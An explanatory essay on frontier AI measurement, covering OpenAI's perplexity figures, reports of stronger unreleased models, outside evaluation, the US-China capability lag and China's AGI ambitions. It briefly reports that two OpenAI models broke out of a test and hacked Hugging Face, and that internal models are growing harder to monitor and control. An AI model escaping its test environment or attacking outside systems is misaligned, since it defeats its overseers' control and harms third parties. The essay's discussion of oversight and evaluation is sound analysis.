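A base model predicts text one token at a time. For each token in a test text, it gives a probability to every possible continuation. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

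L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

N is the number of tokens, and perplexity is e^L. In an example from HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026), a model that has narrowed the next token to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, but no model can reach that on real text because the text could usually continue naturally in more than one way.

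OpenAI's test text is a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. The second-to-last column is based on the usual assumption that the logarithms are natural.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What came with it, or is expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 | 0.819 | 2.27 | Similar score to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
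| The model OpenAI used on open problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | A run of major mathematical results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | "Further transformative capabilities", not yet known |

Zvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, despite being released almost three years later. The late-2024 reports that pretraining had stopped delivering large gains at OpenAI look right on these figures. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. The gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, which OpenAI has since released, was very large, and there was a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model.

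OpenAI has now documented, with its own measurements, that it has a stronger base model than the public can use. Outsiders can't tell from the figures how much more that model can do. Pachocki points out that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity, so perplexity did not reflect most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He also warns that nobody knows the lowest perplexity the data allows, and that small gains near that floor may correspond to large gains in ability.

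Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test data. Zvi adds that capabilities and perplexity may have improved together without the improvement in perplexity causing the improvement in capabilities. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers say that a low perplexity score doesn't prove that a model is accurate.

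Comparisons between companies are harder still, because they train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft could compare its score directly with OpenAI's because it divides text into the same tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test text, though this doesn't remove differences in training data. For other companies, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman suggested bits per byte, which is

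L × (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes) ÷ ln 2.

This divides the model's total error by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same however a company splits the text. The companies would still need to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal for pacing AI development. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none will cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. They would then set the next limit. He did not specify the first limit or a date for it. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for such limits, and Sam Altman and Suleyman also supported the plan.

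A footnote by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, bears on whether automating AI research will lead to runaway progress. He attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to automation, though AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to the latest models.

### The Axios report

On 24 November Axios reported that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were far more powerful than the public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Some thought the companies could solve the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. The sources also said that the models were becoming harder to monitor and control.

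OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that releases might slow down because of new safety requirements. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes Anthropic's spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson, as quoted, disputed that the internal models are well ahead.

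Axios's reporting is better evidence than the Q* leak of 2023, which depended on two anonymous sources. Its sources came from inside and outside two rival companies, and other evidence supports part of their account. Mathematicians have verified the Riemann proof, OpenAI has published figures for a stronger base model, and it has acknowledged that two of its models broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

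The evidence is weaker than the number of sources suggests, because colleagues see the same demonstrations and repeat each other's opinions. "Far more powerful" is not a measurement and could describe a lead of three months or eighteen. Інше ТВ's *Біда. Розробники ШІ вже не знають, як його контролювати* (2026) reports that the internal models were not yet superintelligent, meaning that they had not far surpassed human intelligence in nearly every field.

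Most comparisons of American and Chinese AI use public models, so they miss the gap between those models and the ones laboratories keep internal. If American laboratories hold back stronger models for longer than Chinese laboratories do, the American lead is larger than these comparisons suggest, and American laboratories have more room to slow down without losing it.

### What outside access would add

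The evidence about these models comes in four main forms, which establish different things:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | That a precisely stated theorem is true | The checking software and the wording of the theorem |
| Outside evaluation | How a particular model did on particular tasks | That the evaluator had the real model, enough time and freedom to publish |
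| System card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) | What the developer tested and what it says it found | The developer's choice of tests and its honesty |
| A company's own index | Whether its models are improving on one consistent measure | The company's data, method and judgement |

A machine-checked proof requires the least trust but covers the narrowest question. A company's index may address exactly what outsiders want to know, but outsiders often can't recalculate it. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a gain of 6.2 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal test of professional work.

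Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a laboratory, could answer several of the remaining questions. Dario Amodei included them in his September 2026 proposal for slowing frontier AI development. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An embedded evaluator could give the internal and public models the same tasks and measure the difference. The evaluator could also read the logs to find out which Claude model worked on the Riemann hypothesis, how many attempts it needed and which ideas came from Alpöge.

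The public would learn this only if the evaluator could publish it. METR has studied Anthropic, but the public version of its report has redactions. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy commentator, suspects the full version contains perplexity figures like OpenAI's, though he says he has no inside information.

An auditor checks whether a company's records and procedures match its claims. An auditor could confirm, for instance, that OpenAI's test code never got into its training data. Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September that provides for outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary.

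Most disclosure rules apply when a company releases a model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a risk report before a public release, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. A company that doesn't release its best model can avoid publishing such a report. Its SB 53 reports on internal use go to a state office.

Other laws may discourage disclosure. Anthropic is in a quiet period until 14 December because it has just sold shares to the public, and Zvi thinks publishing perplexity figures now could expose it to lawsuits for leaving them out of its prospectus. That might explain why it hasn't published them, although Anthropic has also said it prefers tests of specific capabilities.

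AI Futures Notes makes a more radical proposal, that companies release models capable of automating AI research before using them for that purpose themselves. Outsiders could then test each model in time to act on what they found. But rivals could also use it for their own research or for distillation. The post concedes that this would reduce the leading company's advantage and is perhaps the strongest objection. A government that wants to stay as far ahead of China as possible therefore has a reason to keep the public, including its own voters, from finding out how far ahead it is.

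## Measurements of how far China is behind

Public estimates of how close China is vary widely. Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially", in a clip that Brookings played in its June 2026 discussion. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and makes podcasts about AI risk, quotes two other views. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called China "just nanoseconds behind", while David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Most published measurements fall between four and ten months, so Sacks's number is reasonable, whether or not his conclusion is.

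### How to compute a lag

For each day, Epoch AI takes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score of the best Chinese model and finds the last date when the best US model scored no higher. China's lag is the time since that date. Scores within one point count as equal.

For example, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, the best Chinese score at the time. The leading US models had scored about 150 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, with a score of 153.45. That was 1.85 points above Kimi K2.6, so the lag is

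20 April 2026 − 18 November 2025 = 153 days, or about 5 months.

This result depends on the rule used to measure the lag. If scores within two points counted as equal, Kimi K2.6 would be level with Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag, counted from the release of GPT-5.2 in December, would be just over four months. The lag could also be counted from the release of the US model that Kimi K2.6 had caught up with. GPT-5 scored 150 and came out in August 2025, so that lag would be about eight and a half months. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, so a lag based on a single pair of models is only a rough estimate.

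Averages over many days are more reliable than comparisons on a single day. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The shortest lag was four months, and the longest was the 14 months Chinese developers took to pass GPT-4. The data end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

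Epoch AI's newer estimate compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. This overlaps heavily with comparing China and the US, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading US models are closed. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight model from any country was four months behind on average, by a generous test. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open model's best estimate had to be higher, the lag would be six months. The average gap of eight points implies a lag of about seven months, because the frontier advances 14 points a year.

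The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several Chinese models. In April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Jinju Hong of Digital Today reports that the test covered nine benchmarks in five areas and that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. The institute thinks its tests slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

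| Who measured | What they compared | When | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models on the ECI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models on the ECI | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | April 2026 | About 8 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open-weight models and the frontier on cyber tasks | 2026 | 4 to 7 |

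The newest figures suggest that the lag has grown. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an Epoch AI estimate that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. On an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, though the company had recently changed the index in a way that slightly lowered Chinese models' standing. Tom's Hardware projects that the lag could reach nine months, partly because the US government has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad.

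### Kimi K3 and the vanishing gap

Four months earlier, many people thought the gap had closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the reception of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July. In users' comparisons on Arena, K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the general text ranking, and cost 40 percent less.

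The blogger scaling01 pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that those three American models had come out between seven and 49 days before K3. scaling01 rejected the face-value reading of the results, which would put the lag at weeks.

CAISI and the UK institute then tested K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn a software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2 percent, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. The most serious kind of success is making the target run whatever code the attacker wants, which leading US models managed in 20 tasks and K3 in none. CAISI warns that its estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than its estimates for other models because it rests on this one benchmark. Even so, the result is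 hard to reconcile with general parity between K3 and the top US models, although K3 was close to the frontier in some other skills.

K3's high ranking didn't last either. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, after several American releases, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The lag looks shortest when a strong Chinese model comes out, then grows until the next one.

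Claims of parity often use percentages instead of months. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's latest AI Index found the performance gap had largely closed. In October the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3 percent, "the lowest on record" (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). But Abiri cites a Stanford figure of 1.7 percent on Arena in February 2025, so the record must refer to some other measure. Percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing the scale, because a 3 percent difference could be a few weeks of progress on one test and a year on another.

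### Which way the measurements err

Public release dates make the lag look shorter than it is because American laboratories hold back some of their best models. Epoch AI lists this among the reasons its estimate may be too low. Chinese laboratories may also hold models back, and no public benchmark would show it. But they would need a great deal of compute to get ahead in secret, and compute is what they lack most.

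Developers can also train their models for the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates those with public questions from those with private ones. For each benchmark, it measures the time between a closed model first passing a certain score and an open model doing so. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Restricting the comparison to Chinese open models gives almost the same results from mid-2024 onwards. The gap may be larger still on real work, because private benchmarks also tend to use tasks that are easy to mark and therefore easy to train on.

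Exaggerated company claims don't explain this difference. SPAR (2026), a project in an AI safety research programme, found that laboratories reported scores on average five percentage points higher than independent testers did, and that this excess didn't differ significantly between the two countries. Independent testing wouldn't detect that a model had trained on similar questions, because the tester would get the same high score. SPAR also found that the measured gap varied almost fivefold depending on the metric.

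Some errors make the lag look too long. To keep their questions private, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose software can make a model perform slightly worse. OpenAI has had access to most of the FrontierMath problems, which may raise its models' scores. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to pass a threshold first by luck. The true lag on private benchmarks may be somewhat shorter than eight to ten months, but these errors probably don't cancel out the other two. The evidence seems to support a lag of six to nine months for public models, and the lag behind internal American models must be longer.

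A lag in months can also stay the same while the gap in capability grows. On Epoch AI's figures, a seven-month lag corresponded to fewer than five ECI points before frontier progress sped up in April 2024 and almost nine afterwards. The gap in time horizons can grow in the same way. If horizons double every four months, the leader's models can handle tasks 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, times as long as those of a country seven months behind. As the leader's horizon grows from 12 hours to 48, the follower's grows from about three and a half hours to 14, and the difference grows from eight and a half hours to 34.

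If AI were already compounding in the way Chris Brose describes, with better AI helping to build better AI, China should be falling further behind in months as well as in points. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since, but the UK institute finds that it shrank on cyber tasks. A simpler explanation for the recent widening is that Chinese laboratories have less access to chips and to American models' outputs.

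China's lag hardly matters for some dangers, such as misuse, because a model only has to be good enough to help someone do harm. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that China is three to 12 months behind. But its report *Red Lines*, which Huxiu republished in Chinese, notes that DeepSeek R1 scored 38.6 percent on a test of virology skills, compared with a human average of 22.6 percent.

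### DeepSeek R1 and the $6 million

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model similar to OpenAI's o1, on 20 January 2025. Nvidia soon lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, the largest such loss in US stock market history. Investors were reacting partly to reports that DeepSeek had trained the model for about $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions.

The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the earlier model from which it built R1. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia's H800 chips and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

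2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000.

The number of chip-hours is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that V3's training took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over 2.788 million chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of the H800's rated speed at the usual precision. Large training runs often achieve a similar fraction.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 was the price of renting chips for one successful training run. DeepSeek said in its report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the further training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek put at $294,000 in a *Nature* article in September 2025. Some reporters compared the figure with an American company's whole budget, which covers much more than one run. Dario Amodei, who was arguing for chip controls at the time, made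 the fairer comparison with single American training runs, which he put at a few tens of millions of dollars. He concluded that DeepSeek had come close to US models seven to ten months older for a good deal less money, and that this was in line with the falling cost of training.

Alexandr Wang of Scale AI had a different explanation. He told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which the United States had barred from sale to China, and couldn't admit it. He gave no evidence. The research firm SemiAnalysis later also estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips, but its count included H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules. Wang's number could therefore be about right even if most of the chips were legal. In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s. Nvidia replied that, according to its own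 review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Neither side published proof. DeepSeek has since acknowledged owning some A100s, an older chip, and using them for preparatory experiments.

R1 was a real achievement, but China had still not caught up. R1 matched several of o1-preview's scores 4.3 months after o1-preview's release, the smallest gap that *How far behind are open models?* finds. People who inferred from R1 that China would soon close the remaining gap were extrapolating from the smallest gap so far.

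### Sixteen to one

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. Analysts usually build such estimates by counting chips. They infer how many of each type a company has sold from its revenue and shipments, then convert them to a common unit such as the H100:

total compute = sum over chip types of (number of chips × speed of that chip ÷ speed of an H100).

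The hardest step in these estimates is assigning chips to countries or companies. Smuggled chips don't appear in sales records. Chinese companies can also rent American chips in Malaysia, so an estimate based on where data centres are will understate the computing power Chinese laboratories can use. Rated speed overstates what Chinese chips can do, because they often have less mature software and slower memory. The ratio of sixteen to one is best read as somewhere between about ten to one and a few tens to one. It also compares countries, and a single laboratory's share of its country's chips can be large or small.

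The gap in chip production is wider. 80,000 Hours puts it at about 50 to one, and the figures David Feith cites imply between 43 and 111 to one. China partly makes up for this by using American chips, which should supply about two-thirds of its AI compute by the end of 2027. In 2026 Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits. Smugglers relabelled banned chips with an invented brand. Renting chips is the largest channel. In 2025, for example, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months.

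On compute alone, researchers estimate that China should be about 13 months behind. The reasoning resembles a simple formula. If the leader has R times as much compute, and the compute behind frontier models (adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a factor of g each year, the follower needs

ln R ÷ ln g years

to reach the leader's present position. With R at 16, a lag of 13 months implies that g is about 13. Laboratories don't turn chips into capability this neatly, but the formula shows why a huge difference in compute corresponds to only about a year. China's actual lag is shorter than 13 months, partly because of distillation.

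Reaching a level of capability also takes less compute once someone else has reached it. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek V4 Pro used about a seventh as much training compute as GPT-5, though Epoch AI calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. CAISI found the two about equally capable. Improved methods and imitation let DeepSeek match an eight-month-old model with a fraction of the compute, though imitation alone can't put a lab ahead.

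### Advantages that benchmarks might miss

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, found on a trip to Washington that nobody could tell her how large a lead would be enough. In ChinaTalk, she argues that people discount the benchmarks because they suspect China has an advantage elsewhere. Some of these supposed advantages are in inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and others are in what happens after a model exists, such as commercial success, the use of open-weight models and adoption across the economy. For each input, she asks whether it would matter if the United States slowed down for a while.

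More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing share stay there to work. Some have returned from the United States, including Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. Qian answers that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 were still at US institutions in 2025, but these people had already settled in America, so the figure doesn't show what new graduates will do. DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. Talent affects frontier capability and may be China's best long-term prospect, but a generation of graduates would take many years to change the frontier, much longer than a slowdown of some months would last.

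China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. That could matter if American data centres have to wait for power, and it lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that China produces less per person than America. The per-person comparison is weak because a data centre depends on the power available at its site, not on the national average. Her stronger point is that power is useless without chips and memory, which are China's tightest constraints. Electricity would give China an advantage at the frontier only if it solved its chip problem first.

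**Data.** Chinese companies can read the foreign internet more easily than foreigners can read China's, but American and Chinese laboratories still pretrain on largely the same text, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content and the large Chinese platforms keep their data from one another as well as from outsiders. Qian adds that progress increasingly comes from post-training, the later stages in which a model practises tasks and learns from feedback. She cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute rose from about 5 percent in early 2024 to a projected 55 percent in late 2026, while pretraining's fell from 67 to 7 percent. Pretraining can still use a lot of compute, since the total is growing fast, and OpenAI's perplexity figures suggest that it still produces large gains. China's surveillance system collects vast amounts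 of information, but while its footage may help with facial recognition, it is a poor source of the specialised problems needed for post-training, and Chinese laboratories still buy much of that material.

**Open-weight use.** China has an advantage in the use of open-weight models. *Red Lines* found Chinese models up to 17 times cheaper than comparable American ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. CAISI found that an earlier DeepSeek model trailed the best US models in performance, cost, security and adoption, but had helped drive a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models around the world. Wide use helps China a great deal in the contest for market share and standards, but it does much less for frontier capability, because a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers sends the developer neither money nor data. China's six leading AI companies together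 earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

**Adoption.** A country can gain more from a good model that its factories, hospitals and army use every day than from a better one that they don't use. China's manufacturing base makes it a serious possibility that China will gain more from its models than America does from better ones. Counts of chatbot users suggest that America is ahead in adoption, since ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month and ChatGPT has more than twice as many a week, but these counts cover consumers worldwide and are weak evidence about use in factories. Even if China is ahead in adoption, the race to adopt AI is separate from the race to build AGI. If an American laboratory delayed its next frontier model, American companies could still make better use of the models they already have.

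## Evidence on whether China is racing to AGI

A lag of six to nine months doesn't show that China is trying to overtake the United States. A country that is racing to AGI wants to build it, thinks it is near enough to compete for, and commits money, chips and people to getting there first. China's government and its companies could differ on all these points.

### What the national plans commit China to

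The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and promises to build a "first-mover advantage". China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major theoretical breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council also wanted a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030, related industries worth ten times as much, and AI in use in factories, government and national defence. These are goals for a whole industry, and China could meet them without building AGI.

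The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 aims to spread AI through the economy, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent purposes are to boost growth and cope with demographic change.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature passed in March 2026, mentions AGI. In Euclera's translation, China will encourage work on AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium takes the word "exploring" as a hint that Beijing isn't convinced scaling up current methods is the only route.

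The plan sets specific targets in other areas, such as about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power and 500,000 new 5G-A mobile base stations, but it gives no quantity, date or budget for general AI. An AGI project on the American model would need very large computing clusters, and the plan promises only feasibility studies for those, as it does for a research station on the Moon. It does promise to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", but as part of a brain research programme that also covers treating brain diseases.

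News reports emphasized the plan's "extraordinary measures", which MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) linked to leadership in AI and quantum technology. The plan's chapter on key technologies applies these measures (Euclera uses "unconventional") to fields such as chips, machine tools, basic software and advanced materials. Chips are very important for AI, but the list mostly concerns dependence on foreign suppliers.

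The five-year plan gives AGI only half a sentence, but a commenter on the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* pointed out that the plan's priorities usually affect which provincial leaders win promotion, so the wording can commit state resources in a way that the 2017 document didn't. The commenter expected more concrete policies to follow. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* describes 19 measures that the Party leadership and the State Council issued in October 2026. The measures promote wider use of AI, faster breakthroughs in strategic technologies and systems for monitoring risk. They also discourage speculative or duplicative investment, which could mean that Beijing fears a bubble or that it wants to concentrate money in fewer projects.

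### A term with two meanings

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". A model that can translate, write code and answer medical questions is general-purpose even if it falls well short of people at most tasks. When the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, called for developing *tongyong* AI in spring 2023, it might have meant AGI or simply systems like ChatGPT. A few months later, an article in the Party newspaper People's Daily explained the term by contrasting it with specialised AI, and said that general-purpose AI was still at an early stage.

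The ambiguity weakens Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, the most detailed argument that Beijing wants AGI. At a June 2025 meeting, China's industry ministry told officials to plan for both "general large models" and "industry-specific" ones, and Jamestown concludes that AGI was now part of national industrial strategy. But "general" here means "not industry-specific", which describes any ordinary chatbot model. Jamestown also treats the AI agents in the AI+ Initiative as "applied AGI", but that label is Jamestown's own.

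Some of Jamestown's other evidence is harder to dismiss. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", which included pooling computing power from several cloud providers and developing tests for AGI. The national plan of 2026 uses almost the same phrase, so one city's aim became national policy, at least in words, within three years. Jamestown also argues that deploying AI and advancing its capabilities support each other. If so, the Chinese government's enthusiasm for applications isn't evidence that it lacks interest in AGI.

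The institute's director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that scaling up language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), think that a true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. So although the institute shows that the Chinese state pays for research on general intelligence, it is poor evidence that the state has joined the American contest to train the most capable language model.

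### ChinaTalk's believer and sceptic

In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk published a debate between two fictional characters, one who believes China is racing to beat the United States to AGI and one who doubts it.

People who believe China is racing to AGI point first to its leadership. China set up a national chip fund in 2014 and published its AI plan in 2017, and the Politburo used the term for AGI at a meeting in 2023. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in People's Daily that the world was passing "from weak AI to strong AI". He called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of his company's breakthrough.

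Leaders of Chinese AI companies have said they are pursuing AGI. Liang has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said his company was planning for AGI with an "aim to lead the world", and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI his company's ultimate goal. Investment is also growing. The Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI over five years, and Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) over three, more than its capital spending in the previous decade. Those who believe China is racing to AGI say that any lack of clusters as large as America's is due to export controls, which keep China from buying the chips.

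The sceptic replies that making AI a priority isn't the same as racing to AGI. The "megaproject" that followed the 2017 plan received only about $300 million, split among dozens of small research projects. When the industry ministry included AGI in a funding round, it asked for data centres with 1,024 processors and listed AGI alongside the metaverse. After Liang's meeting with the premier, the government's annual work report promoted the use of large models and "AI-enabled phones and computers". In 2023, regulators made Baidu wait months for permission to release its chatbot, which suggests that the government was not in a hurry.

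The sceptic then points out that the Bank of China's programme comes to $28 billion a year for everything from chips to biomanufacturing, while planned spending on OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project was $100 billion a year. Alibaba's plan comes to $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024. No leading Chinese start-up had a valuation above $3.3 billion, except perhaps DeepSeek, which has no outside investors. Some founders also had doubts, including Baidu's Robin Li, who said that the best AI was "far from AGI".

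The best argument that China is not racing to AGI is that it has not concentrated its AI chips. It added more than a million in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they were spread across many small sites, many of them partly idle. Export controls can explain why China has too few chips, but not why nobody concentrated the ones it had in large clusters.

The spending comparison is less convincing, because a poorer competitor spends less however hard it tries. The weakest argument from those who believe China is racing is that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang was only being diplomatic, to calm Americans, when he said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". If they treat ambitious statements as proof of a race and cautious ones as proof of concealment, nothing a Chinese official says could count against their view.

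ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially about the government. It added that the question treats China as a single actor, although some founders dream of AGI while officials mostly want practical results. The founders' statements are good evidence that parts of the industry want AGI, though founders also need to impress investors. ChinaTalk said it would change its mind if it saw the government or major investors "radically centralizing resources while changing their tone".

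### What has changed since 2025

The tone has changed, most clearly among companies. In September 2025 Eddie Wu called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. By November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs (2026) collects these remarks in *Trump on superintelligence* and describes Chinese companies as "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they believe in AGI but not yet in AI that far surpasses people. Wu is an exception, and the description is one observer's impression. If it is right, these companies have less reason to see coming second as a disaster, because lasting dominance is supposed to come from runaway improvement beyond the human level.

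The Party has also begun to discuss superintelligence more openly. On 16 November 2026 its theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers take the Chinese phrase to mean a "burst" of intelligence in a looser sense, and the article may express only the journal's view. The article doesn't call for slowing AI development. It is evidence that Party theorists take the risk seriously, but not that China is racing, because leaders who believed the warning might either hurry to control the technology first or hold back.

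The state has made its biggest efforts on chips. In January 2026 Xi told the Politburo to "adopt extraordinary measures to intensify the drive for core technologies". Buckley and Barnes report in *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal* that China's main spy agency has run a campaign for at least two years to help Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips. The team running it reports directly to the minister of state security. The account relies on anonymous officials from other governments, and China rejects the espionage allegations in a related case as fabrication. If the account is accurate, it is better evidence than any speech that the state badly wants AI chips, because smuggling is risky. But the state would need those chips for factories, surveillance and weapons as well as for AGI.

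After the Five-Year Plan appeared, Transformer still found no concerted government effort to centralise compute. The plan does provide for a national system to monitor and schedule computing power, which could one day help officials direct chips to a single project. But one of its stated aims is to make computing cheaper for small and medium-sized businesses, which would spread it more widely. The public evidence therefore shows the change in tone that ChinaTalk's test requires, but not the centralisation.

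### Would a secret project show?

When Sam Altman asked for billions in public money in 2017, he claimed that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project". According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, an intelligence official came to think that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". No such project has come to light in the nine years since. China's best-known models have come from companies, including DeepSeek, which is funded entirely by its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer.

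A well-hidden project might still exist, so it helps to ask what traces one would leave. Suppose it used 100,000 advanced chips, the size of the largest American clusters when ChinaTalk staged its debate. That is about a tenth of the AI chips China added in 2024. Each chip draws roughly 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling about double that, so the site would need

100,000 × 0.7 kW × 2 = 140 megawatts.

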